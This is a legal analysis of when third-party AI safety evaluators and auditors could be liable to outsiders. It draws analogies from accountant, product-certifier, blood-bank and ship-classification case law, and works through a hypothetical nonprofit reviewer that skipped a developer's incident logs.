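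Few courts followed *Rosenblum*. By 1992 the highest courts of Wisconsin and Mississippi had endorsed foreseeability, but at least four other state supreme courts had expressly rejected it. The New Jersey legislature then overruled *Rosenblum* for accountants in a statute approved in March 1995 and reproduced in *The Privity Law* by the NJCPA, the state's society of certified public accountants. An outsider must now show, among other things, that the accountant knew at the start of the job, or agreed with the client later, that the client would pass the work to that outsider. The New Jersey Supreme Court read the statute strictly in *Cast Art Industries v. KPMG* (2012). The Gibbons Law Alert explains that the court rejected a lower court's view that learning of the outsider partway through an audit was enough.

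The reversal may not cover AI evaluators. According to the NJCPA, the statute defines an "accountant" as a registered certified public accountant or an accounting firm, and a technical nonprofit is neither. In a New Jersey court, the company could therefore argue that *Rosenblum* still governs attesters who are not accountants. The nonprofit would reply that the legislature rejected the policy behind *Rosenblum*, and that it would be strange to treat a charity more harshly than a large accounting firm. The company's reading fits the words of the statute better, but a cautious judge might well prefer the nonprofit's.

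### Bily and the reasons for a limit

OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are all based in California, so the state's rule is especially important. It comes from a lawsuit over the collapse of Osborne Computer. Arthur Young gave Osborne a clean opinion on its 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000. The investors' expert witness found more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and concluded that Osborne had actually lost over $3 million. A senior auditor at Arthur Young had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and suggested warning the board about weak controls, but his superiors did not warn it. Osborne filed for bankruptcy in September 1983, and a jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million.

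In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992), the California Supreme Court overturned the investors' award and divided claims against auditors into three kinds. Only the client can sue for careless work alone. People whom the auditor means to influence in a particular transaction can sue for negligent misrepresentation under section 552. Anyone the auditor could reasonably foresee relying on the report can sue for fraud. The investors had won only on their claim of careless work, and the jury had cleared Arthur Young of negligent misrepresentation and fraud.

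In California, then, the company could not recover its losses just by showing that the nonprofit's staff never opened the logs. It would have to identify a false statement and show that the nonprofit made it to guide buyers like the company. Calling the statement an opinion might not protect the nonprofit, because the court accepted that an expert's deliberate professional opinion can count as a statement of fact.

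The court gave three main reasons for this limit, and they do not apply equally well to AI. The first was that an auditor's liability could far exceed its fault. The client prepares the accounts, controls most of the information and decides who sees the report, yet after a bankruptcy the auditor faces the entire loss. An AI evaluator is in much the same position, since the developer builds the model and chooses what the evaluator may see. The court also thought few financial audits could withstand scrutiny in hindsight, even though a standard guide to the auditing rules ran to more than 1,000 pages, and AI evaluators have less professional guidance than auditors. But a large developer, unlike a bankrupt audit client, will probably still be solvent after an accident, so the evaluator need not be the only defendant able to pay. Even so, the developer's contract may cap what its customers can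 recover, and a customer who reaches the cap will look for someone else to sue.

The court's second reason was that lenders and investors can protect themselves by investigating, commissioning their own audit or bargaining for better terms. The analogy is weakest here. A company buying access to a model can ask for a warranty, but it usually can't investigate evidence that the developer withholds, which is why it relies on the nonprofit. Small customers may not be able to bargain at all.

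Third, the court doubted that wider liability would improve audits and thought it might make them scarcer and more expensive. The court offered little data to support this view, though nobody had shown it data to the contrary.

*Bily* does not protect every professional whose work affects strangers. In *Beacon Residential v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill*, a 2014 case about condominiums that allegedly became too hot to live in, the California Supreme Court held that a project's principal architects owed a duty to future homeowners. Architects shape the building itself, and the court did not expect ordinary homebuyers to commission their own design review. An evaluator that only reads a risk report looks much more like Arthur Young than like an architect. If it also helped design the model's safeguards, a claimant could argue that its role was closer to an architect's.

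### Britain and Canada look to the purpose of the audit

The leading British case, *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990), also arose from a takeover. Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical goods company, and then took it over after its audited accounts reported a profit of about £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that the accounts should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, even if this was true.

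A claimant had to show that its loss was foreseeable, that it had a sufficiently close relationship with the auditor and that it was fair to impose a duty. The judges found no such relationship because British law required company audits to let shareholders as a body supervise the directors, not to help individuals choose investments. Caparo lost even though it already owned shares when it bought more.

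Canada's Supreme Court reached a similar result for shareholders in *Hercules Managements v. Ernst & Young* (1997). In *Deloitte & Touche v. Livent* (2017), it considered the purpose of the auditor's work in deciding a claim from the audited company itself, brought by a court-appointed receiver. Managers of Livent, a theatre company, had falsified its books, and Deloitte had failed to expose them. Deloitte had helped with a press release and a letter meant to attract investors, and later carried out Livent's yearly audit. A majority held Deloitte liable for losses connected with the audit, because an audit is supposed to help shareholders supervise management. The court refused damages connected with the investment material, which served a different purpose, and cut the award from C$84.75 million to about C$40.4 million.

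*Livent* shows that an auditor's greatest liability risk can come from its own client. If an AI developer collapsed after an accident, its receiver could allege that a careless evaluator had falsely reassured the board. The evaluator would have a good defense if it had done a METR-style review, because those reviews exist mainly to inform the public. That defense would be weaker if the evaluator had also agreed to alert the board to weaknesses.

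### Does a compulsory audit widen the class?

Under section 552(3), people who are under a public duty to give information can also be liable to anyone in the class that the duty exists to protect, for losses in the kinds of transaction in which the law meant to protect that class. The usual examples are officials. In *Rosenblum*, the New Jersey Supreme Court endorsed an earlier ruling that a notary must take care towards any member of the public who might reasonably rely on the notary's certificate. The nonprofit reviewed the risk report voluntarily, so section 552(3) would not help the company in the running example. It is harder to say whether the rule covers an Illinois audit, because state law requires the audit.

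Claimants have a respectable argument that the section applies there. Illinois requires the audit report to be published, even if redacted, unlike a private audit that a client happens to show its bank. The public is also the obvious beneficiary, since the developer already knows how it runs its safety programme. An auditor who accepts the job knows all this and can set its fee accordingly.

The auditor would first reply that the public duty belongs to the developer. The Act requires the developer to hire an auditor and publish the report, and the auditor gives the report to its client under a contract. Claimants could answer that the Act specifies what the auditor must put in the report. But the auditor is still free to turn down the work, unlike a notary, whose office the state created to serve the public.

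A stronger objection is that the Illinois Act addresses a different kind of loss. It deals with catastrophic risks, mainly mass casualties and enormous property damage, and nothing in it suggests that the legislature wanted to protect businesses choosing software. Its exclusion of falls in share value also counts against claims by people trading shares. *Caparo* supports this objection, because the audit in that case was compulsory too and the judges still refused to extend the auditor's duty beyond the purpose of the law. A broad reading of section 552(3) would also imply that every investor in a listed company can sue its auditor for negligence, because federal law requires those companies to have their accounts audited. American courts have not generally accepted that conclusion.

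Section 552(3) probably would not help the company even if the audit was compulsory, and the shareholders' argument is weaker still. A business that could show it suffered property damage in the kind of disaster the Act addresses might have a better argument, but it would need section 552 less, because that section is mainly about financial loss.

### The Illinois shield for accountants

Illinois has another statute that could decide such a case before a court reached section 552. In the 1980s the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had written a model bill and was lobbying for laws to restore the privity requirement, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Illinois pulls accountants out of the line of fire from third-party lawsuits*. Illinois passed its version in 1986. Polelle's *Accountants' Privity Shield* called the standard of liability "peculiar" and argued that it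 was bad policy and raised problems under the state constitution. The amended law is now *225 ILCS 450/30.1*.

Under section 30.1, a person or firm "licensed or authorized to practice under this Act" is not liable to anyone outside the contract for its professional services, with two exceptions. The first covers fraud and intentional misrepresentation. The second applies if the accountant knew that a primary intent of the client was for the work to benefit or influence the person suing. An accountant can narrow the second exception by naming the people who are meant to rely on the work in a letter to the client and sending them a copy. No one else outside the contract can then sue under that exception. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary of *Atlas v. Mayer Hoffman McCann* (2019), companies that had lost money to an embezzling employee sued the accountants who failed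 to notice the theft. The appeal court upheld the dismissal because the auditing contract met the statute's requirements for such a written notice.

The protection depends on the auditor's licence. A licensed accounting firm that carried out an Illinois AI audit would have a good claim to it, since section 30.1 refers to "professional services" without limiting them to financial work. The firm would probably defeat an objection that checking an AI safety framework isn't accountancy. The purposes of the accounting law, set out in *225 ILCS 450/0.02*, include promoting dependable information for "assessing the status or performance" of enterprises, and accountants already examine compliance with laws and contracts under their profession's standards.

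Section 30.1 would not protect a nonprofit evaluator without an accounting licence, even if it did the same audit and made the same mistake as a licensed firm. It also would not protect a consultancy such as Accenture, unless the entity doing the audit had a licence. The statute protects a licensed firm's employees and partners but does not mention subcontractors. If an accounting firm hired outside AI specialists to do the technical work, the specialists might be the only ones a claimant could sue.

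Without the shield, the nonprofit would depend on Illinois case law, which also limits claims for purely financial loss but allows some against people in the business of supplying information. In *Rozny v. Marnul* (1969), the Illinois Supreme Court held a land surveyor liable to later homebuyers he had never met. His survey carried an "absolute guarantee" of accuracy, and the court noted that only a few people were likely to rely on a survey of one house. Far more people could read a statement about a widely used AI model, so the company could still lose. But the nonprofit would have to argue the point in court, while an accounting firm could probably get the negligence claim dismissed at the start.

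This result is hard to defend as AI policy. Illinois wrote section 30.1 for financial audits decades before it required AI audits. Together, the two laws give the firms with the most money to pay claims more protection than small technical groups. If section 552(3) applied to Illinois AI audits, the extra liability would fall only on auditors without an accounting licence, because section 30.1 has no exception for public duties.

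### Expert liability in a share offering

Some shareholders can avoid most of these limits by suing under securities law. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it normally files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, describing its business and finances. If an important part of that document is false or misleading, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who acquired the shares sue the company, its directors and certain experts.

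The experts include accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority" to a statement. An expert is responsible only for its own part of the document. Claimants do not have to prove that the expert was careless or, usually, that they read its statement. The expert must instead prove *due diligence*, meaning that it made a reasonable investigation and believed, on reasonable grounds, that its statement was true.

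In *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968), the judge found that an auditor's review fell short of the accounting profession's own standards, and said he would not hold accountants to higher ones. Peat, Marwick had audited a builder of bowling alleys and then had to check for later changes before the company sold securities. The firm gave this review to an accountant who had not yet qualified as a certified public accountant. He spent about 20 hours on it and accepted management's answers to his questions without verifying them. An AI evaluator would be open to similar criticism if its staff sent questions to a developer but never opened the available logs.

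The law limits this liability in ways that help an expert estimate its exposure. As the California Supreme Court noted in *Bily*, damages cannot exceed what the purchaser lost or the total value of the offering. The US Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that claimants must also show that they bought shares registered under the misleading document, which excludes people who bought other shares in the same company.

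Several things would have to happen before an AI attester became a section 11 expert:

1. The developer would have to include the attester's conclusion in its registration statement, or use its report in connection with that document.
2. The document would have to name the attester as having prepared or certified that material.
3. The attester would have to consent. Securities rules require written consent when a company quotes or summarises an expert's report as the work of an expert.
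4. A court would have to accept that the attester's profession gives authority to its statement. AI evaluation is a young occupation without a common licence, but a court could reasonably treat technical safety testing like engineering, especially if the attester held a state registration or designation.

The nonprofit does not become a section 11 expert by publishing a review on its own website, even if the developer sells shares the following week. Its simplest protection is to refuse consent to be named as an expert in the registration statement. If it did consent, calling its conclusion an opinion would protect it only partly. In *Omnicare* (2015) the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about how the speaker reached it. An investor told that the withheld material supports a "low risk" conclusion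 would probably want to know that nobody had opened the incident logs.

Shareholders who bought in ordinary trading can sue under other parts of securities law, but the main anti-fraud rule requires them to prove that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly, not just carelessly.

### The buyer and the shareholders under each rule

The table assumes that the nonprofit's statement was false, that its staff were careless and that this caused the losses. It leaves out fraud.

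| Rule | The company that bought access | The developer's shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Near-privity (New York) | Loses unless the nonprofit dealt with it directly | Lose |
| Section 552(2) (California and many other states) | Probably loses, unless the nonprofit knew that the statement would guide a limited group of buyers | Lose, because the nonprofit did not aim the statement at share purchases |
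| Foreseeability (*Rosenblum*) | Probably wins | Mostly lose; someone who received the statement from the developer when buying shares might win |
| Purpose of the work (Britain and Canada) | Loses unless the nonprofit made the statement to guide such purchases | Lose as individuals |
| Section 552(3) | No claim after a voluntary review; a weak one after a compulsory audit | No claim after a voluntary review; a very weak one after a compulsory audit |
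| Section 11 | No claim, because it bought access and not shares | Purchasers in the offering can sue if the developer named the nonprofit as an expert with its consent |

Before signing the contract, the company could have improved its position by writing to the nonprofit, describing the purchase and asking whether the "low risk" conclusion covered its planned use. If the nonprofit had answered yes, knowing that the deal depended on the answer, the company would have had a good claim under section 552(2) and quite possibly in New York. A well-advised nonprofit would refuse to answer, or would charge for a separate review under a contract that limits its liability. Large buyers can afford such a review, but smaller ones will usually have only the public statement to rely on. They will rarely be able to sue over that statement unless they can prove fraud, except in the few places that still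 use the foreseeability test.

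## When is a tester or endorser liable for physical injury?

The hospital patients in the running example start from a stronger position than the company that lost $40 million, because they suffered physical injuries. *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms*, a 2021 California appeal excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, shows why the kind of harm matters. Leining objected to a certification that the chickens had been humanely raised, and one judge pointed the parties to an older case about a magazine's seal of approval. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, the theory from that case failed because Leining had no physical injury. If a careless safety certificate had led her to eat contaminated chicken, she could at least have tried that theory.

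### The two rules

American courts often start from two sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. *Section 311* covers false information. The claimant must prove that:

- the defendant gave someone false information and was careless, either in checking it or in how it passed it on;
- that person reasonably relied on the information and acted on it;
- the action caused physical harm to that person, or to someone else whom the defendant should have expected it to endanger.

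Somebody has to have acted on the false information, but the person who got hurt need not have heard of it.

*Section 324A* covers services. Someone who agrees to inspect a landlord's lift, for example, can owe a duty to the people who ride in it. The California Supreme Court, in *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998), divided the section into five elements:

1. The defendant undertook to perform a service for someone else, whether or not for pay.
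2. It should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect third persons.
3. It performed the service carelessly.
4. The carelessness resulted in physical harm to those third persons.
5. Either the carelessness increased the risk of the harm, or the defendant had taken over a duty that its client owed to the third persons, or the harm came about because the client or the third persons relied on the service.

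Refusing a fee does not help an evaluator under the first element. A claimant who cannot show that anyone relied on the evaluator can still satisfy the fifth element, since reliance is only one of the three possible links.

### Seals and safety labels

In March 1966, a woman named Hanberry slipped and fell on her vinyl kitchen floor in shoes she had bought that day. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, whose publisher, Hearst, told readers that it satisfied itself that products advertised in the magazine were "good ones". Hanberry alleged that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly. A trial judge dismissed her claims against Hearst, but the California Court of Appeal revived the one for negligent misrepresentation in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969).

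Hanberry said that Hearst had taken money for the advertising and for the use of its seal. The court reasoned that Hearst had lent its reputation to the sale, and that the whole purpose of the seal was to persuade people to buy. It rejected Hearst's argument that "good ones" was only an opinion, because Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested party with special knowledge of the product. The seal's promise of a refund or replacement also did not limit what Hearst might owe for an injury. The ruling concerned only whether Hanberry's allegations, if true, would support a claim. The court acknowledged that new soles may often be slippery, as Hearst argued.

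The court also refused to make Hearst liable without proof of carelessness. Hearst had claimed, at most, to have examined samples, and a defective pair of shoes could leave the factory even if the design was sound. AI evaluators would benefit from the same reasoning because they test particular versions of a model under particular conditions. A claimant would have to show that the testing was careless, not just that the model turned out to be dangerous.

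In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal refused to extend this liability to a magazine that had only run an advertisement. A newspaper that reports the nonprofit's "low risk" verdict is in much the same position, but the nonprofit itself looks more like Hearst.

Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a nonprofit that tests products for fire and other hazards, faced a similar claim from a man who had not chosen the product. In January 1963 Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire at the Virginia apartment complex where he worked when a colleague's extinguisher exploded and injured him. UL had listed that make of extinguisher as meeting its standards, and UL's name was on the label. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware found no earlier decision on whether a testing company was liable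 in this situation.

UL argued that it did not approve designs. The judge thought this strained the meaning of words, since UL refused to list products that failed its standards. He also noted that the county's fire code let officials rely on a UL listing when deciding which extinguishers apartment houses had to install. He applied section 324A and sent the case to trial, but he only assumed for the sake of argument that UL had been careless. UL still had a promising defence, because it blamed the explosion on the manufacturer's poor brazing of the metal and not on the design. An AI evaluator could make a similar argument if the developer weakened the model's safeguards after the tests.

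UL fared better in *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a 2003 California appeal. Raymond Dekens had cancer caused by asbestos, and his family said he was exposed to it while repairing small appliances that UL had certified. The court held that by testing appliances for safety, UL had not undertaken to protect repairers from asbestos disease. An evaluator that vouched only for a model's safety from biological risks could use the same defense against the hospital patients' claims. That defense would be much harder for the nonprofit in the example, because it vouched for a general "low risk" conclusion.

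### The reference that left out the complaints

Randi W. was 13 when, according to her lawsuit, the vice-principal of her California school sexually assaulted her. She sued four school districts that had previously employed him. According to Pfotenhauer's summary of *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*, the districts allegedly knew of complaints of sexual misconduct against him but still wrote him letters of unreserved praise. Her school relied on the letters, but there is no suggestion that she ever saw them.

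The California Supreme Court allowed her claims for negligent misrepresentation and fraud in January 1997. As Education Week (1997) reported, the court held that the writer of a reference must not misrepresent the facts if doing so would create a "substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury". The writer owes that duty to both the prospective employer and third persons. The districts could have declined to recommend him. If the allegations were true, they were wrong to praise him while leaving out facts that would have changed how any school read the praise.

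*Randi W.* is the closest case to the patients' situation because the person who relied on the statement was not the person who got hurt. But the districts allegedly knew about the complaints, while the nonprofit did not know what the incident logs contained because it never opened them. The patients would therefore have to combine the two California cases, using *Randi W.* to show that a victim need not have relied on the statement and *Hanberry* to show that failing to check can be enough for liability.

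### One standards body, two outcomes

In 1984 hospitals had no direct test for HIV in donated blood, but they could use a *surrogate test*, which looked for signs of hepatitis B because many people at high risk of AIDS had also had hepatitis B. The American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), a nonprofit that set standards for blood banks and inspected them, did not recommend surrogate testing. Two patients who caught HIV from transfusions that year sued the AABB, one in New Jersey and one in California.

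William Snyder received infected blood during heart surgery in August 1984. A jury found that the AABB had been negligent in not recommending the test and held it responsible for 30% of his $1.35 million in damages, or $405,000. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the award. The court stressed that the AABB had sought responsibility for the safety of blood and had encouraged hospitals and patients to rely on it. New Jersey's health department accepted the AABB's inspection reports in place of its own inspections when it renewed licences.

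Two pieces of evidence hurt the AABB. In December 1982 the chairman of its committee on diseases spread by transfusion wrote in an internal memo that his "current best guess" was an infectious agent that blood could carry. A month later the AABB joined a public statement calling this possibility "still unproven". At trial, the director of the local blood centre testified that the centre would have used a laboratory test if the AABB had recommended one, and the centre's medical director agreed. Few claimants can prove so directly that different advice would have changed behaviour.

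The California patient was a ten-week-old baby who had heart surgery in December 1984. His lawyers argued that the AABB should also have recommended asking donors directly whether they belonged to high-risk groups and letting families choose their own donors. In *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), the California Court of Appeal held that the AABB owed him no duty. The court reasoned that nobody at the time could reasonably have foreseen that these measures would make blood safer. No federal health agency had recommended the surrogate test, and critics feared that it would attract high-risk donors who wanted to learn whether they had AIDS.

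The California judges thought the New Jersey judges had used hindsight and answered the wrong question. The AABB had already acted on the assumption that blood could carry AIDS, so in their view the question was whether the surrogate test would have reduced the danger. They also feared that liability for choosing the wrong side of a scientific debate would drive experts out of setting standards. This criticism has some force, because a deadly risk does not prove that a particular precaution works. But the New Jersey judges had reasoned that, even during a scientific debate, an organisation at some stage has enough information to act.

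The evidence on causation also differed. The California record contained no evidence that the measures would have excluded the infected donor. The local blood bank already let families choose donors, although the AABB had advised against it. Even if the AABB had owed a duty, the baby's claim might have failed on causation.

Courts in New York and Louisiana followed the New Jersey decision, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2000). The California decision, *N.N.V. v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks*, may be narrower than it looks. Amos, dissenting in part, pointed out that the majority had left open whether the AABB owed any duty to people who receive blood.

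An evaluator could rely on the California decision if it read the incident logs and applied a method that most of its peers accept, but reached the wrong conclusion. The decision would help the nonprofit much less, because skipping the logs is not a position in a scientific debate.

### What separates the wins from the losses

In *FNS Mortgage v. Pacific General* (1994), a plumbing association listed plastic pipes as meeting its code even though it had found them defective. The California Court of Appeal distinguished that case in its blood-bank decision because the plumbing association had inspected a particular manufacturer, while the baby's claim concerned only general standards.

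*Artiglio* concerned silicone breast implants. Dow Chemical had researched the toxicity of silicone, mostly in the 1940s and 1950s, for Dow Corning, a company it half owned. Dow Corning began its first trials of breast implants in 1962, and Dow Chemical never tested the implants. The California Supreme Court ruled that Dow Chemical owed no duty to the women who sued, because the connection between its early research and their injuries was too remote. Justice Stanley Mosk dissented. He noted that doctors had put silicone inside a patient by 1950, and argued that Dow Chemical should have foreseen some danger to people with implants.

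| Case | What the attester did | Who acted on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hanberry* | Let a seller use its seal for money | The injured buyer | Claim could proceed |
| *Hempstead* | Listed an extinguisher as meeting its standards | Probably the apartment owner and fire officials | Claim went to trial |
| *FNS* | Listed pipes that it knew were defective | Building officials | Association subject to liability |
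| *Randi W.* | Praised a man and omitted complaints | The school that hired him | Claims could proceed |
| *Snyder* | Did not recommend a blood test | The local blood centre | Patient won $405,000 |
| *N.N.V.* | Did not recommend the same test and two other measures | Nobody, on the evidence | Patient lost |
| *Artiglio* | Researched a material years before its use in breast implants | Dow Corning, in its early work | Patients lost |

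An endorser can be liable without being paid. Payment helped Hanberry because it showed that Hearst had a commercial reason to encourage sales, but a former employer usually writes a reference for free, and section 324A expressly covers unpaid work. A nonprofit that takes no money from developers may look more trustworthy to a jury, but it is not exempt.

Control over the product explains a little more. New Jersey's judges emphasised the AABB's power over its members, and the plumbing association could keep a pipe off the market by refusing to list it. But the AABB won in California even though the state had written its standards into law, and the former employers in *Randi W.* had no control over whom another school hired.

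Reliance is a better guide to liability. In the cases that claimants won or were allowed to continue, someone who could have avoided the danger, though not necessarily the victim, was likely to act on the attester's word. The attester had usually also made claims about the specific thing that caused the injury, such as a model of fire extinguisher or a named man, whereas Dow Chemical had studied a family of chemicals.

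Judges need not decide whether anyone relied on the attester if they find that it increased the risk. That finding depends on what they compare the danger with. In *Hempstead*, the judge compared the danger after a careless approval with the danger after a careful one, so almost every careless check would count as increasing the risk. Some federal courts have instead compared the danger with what it would have been if nobody had checked, which favors defendants. Under that comparison, the nonprofit would not be liable under this part of section 324A unless its statement had led someone to release the model, buy it or drop a precaution.

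### Two certifiers and two disasters

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Regulators stopped sales in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. European law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved it. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory regularly but announced its visits in advance.

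Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland and argued that the manufacturer's delivery records would have exposed the fraud. In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps to meet their obligations if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court accepted that the law aimed to protect patients but left each country to set the conditions for compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

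In 2021, however, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent, even though PIP had deliberately deceived it. *Schmitt* suggests that the nonprofit's liability would depend largely on what its staff did read. If an interview or a risk report mentioned a strange incident, they would have had a reason to open the logs. Without such a warning, they could argue that a sensible reviewer has to choose what to read.

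In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The mining company Vale owned the dam. A Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a different German certifier, had declared it stable the year before. Prosecutors alleged that engineers knew the margin of safety was too thin when they signed the declaration. In January 2020 they charged 16 people, including five from TÜV SÜD, with homicide. Relatives of a victim and the town of Brumadinho took legal action against the German parent company in Munich. TÜV SÜD denied that it was legally responsible.

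PIP needed a certificate to sell its implants in Europe, and Brazilian rules required a declaration that the dam was stable, so either company would have faced immediate legal trouble if its certifier had refused. But an AI developer can generally release a model whatever an evaluator thinks of it, and even the compulsory audits in Illinois don't give the auditor a veto over releases. This makes it harder for the patients to prove that an honest verdict would have saved them.

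### The patients' case against the nonprofit

Under section 324A, the nonprofit would first argue that it provided no service to the developer, because it took no fee and wrote for the public. The patients could reply that it reviewed the developer's report with the developer's cooperation, and that the developer got a favourable verdict to show customers. They would have little trouble meeting the second element, because the nonprofit was judging whether a model could cause serious harm and, unlike Dow Chemical's research, its work came shortly before the accident. The nonprofit could still argue that its review was an extra check, not a necessary one, since the developer had its own safety staff.

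The fifth element is the hardest to prove. The nonprofit probably didn't take over the developer's duty to the public, because the developer kept its own staff and made its own decision to release the model. The patients would therefore probably have to show increased risk or reliance. Their case would be much stronger with an internal email showing that executives shortened their own review because outsiders were doing one, or with evidence that the board had made the release depend on a favourable statement.

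The patients never relied on the statement, so section 311 requires them to show that someone else did. If the hospital bought the model after reading the statement, the patients' claim closely resembles *Randi W.* The hospital corresponds to the school that hired the vice-principal, and the nonprofit should have expected patients to be harmed if a hospital installed an unsafe system.

The claim is weaker if the hospital was not a customer and another business's agents broke into its network. The patients would then need to show that this business relied on the statement, and that the nonprofit should have expected the business's use of the model to endanger outsiders. They could point to the subject of the review, since people worry about advanced agents partly because they could harm strangers. But if the business never read the statement, the patients have no claim under section 311 unless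 the developer relied on it. That would be hard to show, because the logs were the developer's own and it could have read them at any time.

Whichever section they use, the patients also have to prove that the logs would have made a difference. *Snyder* shows the kind of evidence that works. They would want the executive who approved the release to testify that the company would have waited if the nonprofit had reported a problem. An executive whose company is also a defendant has mixed motives, because by testifying to this he or she would shift some blame to the nonprofit but admit that the company could have waited. A record of the company delaying an earlier model after an evaluator's warning would be more convincing.

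A New Jersey court would probably accept that the nonprofit owed the patients a duty. A California court might well accept this too if the hospital had relied on the statement, but would be less likely to otherwise. In both states, the patients would be more likely to lose on causation than the worker whose extinguisher exploded, who only had to show that a bad design caused the explosion.

If the patients won, even a modest share of the blame could ruin the nonprofit. Suppose their damages came to $60 million and a jury assigned the nonprofit 30%, the share the *Snyder* jury assigned the AABB. The nonprofit would owe $18 million and has only $20 million in assets. It could owe more in California, where a defendant may have to cover all of a claimant's medical bills and lost earnings if the other defendants cannot pay, though it pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

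## Why have ship classification societies mostly escaped liability to outsiders?

A merchant ship normally needs a certificate from a *classification society*, a private body that writes technical rules for ships and sends surveyors to check whether ships meet them. The shipowner chooses and pays the society. After a sinking, people who lost cargo or relatives, or whose coastline was damaged, have sometimes sued the society, and they have usually failed. Licensed AI auditors would be in a very similar position, so it matters whether the courts' reasons for protecting the societies would also apply to auditors.

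### How classification works

A classification society reviews a ship's design, inspects the ship during construction and surveys it regularly afterwards. If the ship is damaged, a surveyor decides which repairs it needs to stay "in class". An owner who ignores the surveyor can lose the ship's certificate. An unclassed ship is close to useless, because insurance for the ship and its cargo becomes too expensive and no sensible customer will hire it.

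Many societies also work for governments. Under the Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS), the country whose flag a ship flies (the flag state) must ensure that the ship meets minimum standards, but it may entrust the inspections to a society. The same society therefore often issues both a *class certificate* under its own rules and a *statutory certificate* on behalf of the flag state.

Like a classification society, an auditor hired under the Illinois law would be a private body that the inspected company chooses and pays, doing work that a public inspectorate might otherwise do. But a ship surveyor applies detailed written rules to a physical object and can see a crack in a hull, while an AI auditor has few settled rules and often has to examine the developer's account of its own conduct. A surveyor's recommendation also has far more force than an AI evaluator's because marine insurers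 insist that ships be classed.

### The *Nicholas H*

In February 1986 the *Nicholas H* was carrying lead and zinc from South America when its hull cracked. It anchored off Puerto Rico, where a surveyor for the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) recommended permanent repairs. The owners objected because this would have meant unloading the ship and putting it in dry dock. On 2 March the surveyor changed his mind and let it sail with temporary repairs. The welding cracked the next day, and on 9 March the ship sank with cargo worth more than $6 million.

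The cargo owners settled with the shipowners for about $500,000, the legal limit on the shipowners' liability for a ship of that tonnage. They sued NKK for the rest, about $5.7 million. The courts assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that this had caused the loss, and decided only whether NKK owed the cargo owners a duty of care. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords held by four to one that it did not.

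Lord Steyn, writing for the majority, was willing to assume that NKK and the cargo owners had a close enough relationship for a duty of care, and he decided the case on whether imposing one would be fair. His main reason for finding it unfair was that it would disrupt the bargain between shipowners and cargo owners. The Hague Rules (international terms of carriage) and the tonnage limit cap what a shipowner pays, and cargo owners buy insurance for the rest. If societies had to pay cargo claims, they would demand that shipowners reimburse them, and the shipowners would lose the benefit of their cap.

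Lord Steyn also worried about the effect on societies. NKK was a non-profit organisation whose purpose was safety at sea, and states would have to do the work if societies did not. If NKK became another target for lawsuits, it might become more defensive and refuse to survey the ships that most needed it. He saw no reason why a duty would stop at surveys of damaged ships, and NKK carried out about 14,500 surveys a year.

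Lord Lloyd dissented. He thought the case needed only ordinary negligence law, because the cargo owners had suffered physical damage. If a ship repairer's fitter left an inspection cover loose and seawater ruined the cargo, the repairer would be liable. Lord Lloyd could not see why a surveyor who told the fitter to use four bolts instead of six should escape liability. He noted that hospitals were also non-profit and the law did not excuse them. An NKK executive doubted that the society could survive such claims, but Lord Lloyd was sceptical and noted that the court had heard no evidence about the cost of insurance. He would have limited the duty to cases like this one, where the cargo was already on board and in danger when the surveyor was called.

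Lord Lloyd was more convincing than the majority on the evidence. The majority took its predictions about insurance largely from a law journal article, and it was guessing when it feared that liability would make surveyors defensive. A commentary on the legal website Mondaq called the majority's reasoning "disappointing or anachronistic". The majority's point about the bargain is harder to dismiss, though it depends on rules specific to shipping.

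The ruling also concerned only cargo. Lord Lloyd thought it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed a duty to the crew, whose lives depended on his advice, and NKK's barrister was inclined to agree, but the majority did not decide the point. A lawyer for the hospital patients could therefore accept the ruling as correct and still argue that it does not cover them.

### When the owner sues its own inspector

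A shipowner brought the best-known American case. On 29 June 1984 the cruise ship *Sundancer* hit a rock off British Columbia and sank at a nearby pier. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had certified it about two weeks earlier without reporting two holes in a watertight wall and valves missing from the waste-water pipes. Water spread through the holes and the pipes. Some people were injured but nobody died. The owner, Sundance, had paid ABS $85,000 and later sued it for $264 million.

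Sundance Cruises lost its case against the American Bureau of Shipping in the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers New York (*Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping*, 1993). The judges thought that such a small fee could not have been meant to cover such a large risk, and that the industry could not survive if it did. They described the claim as seven hundred times the fee, but by their own figures it was about 3,100 times.

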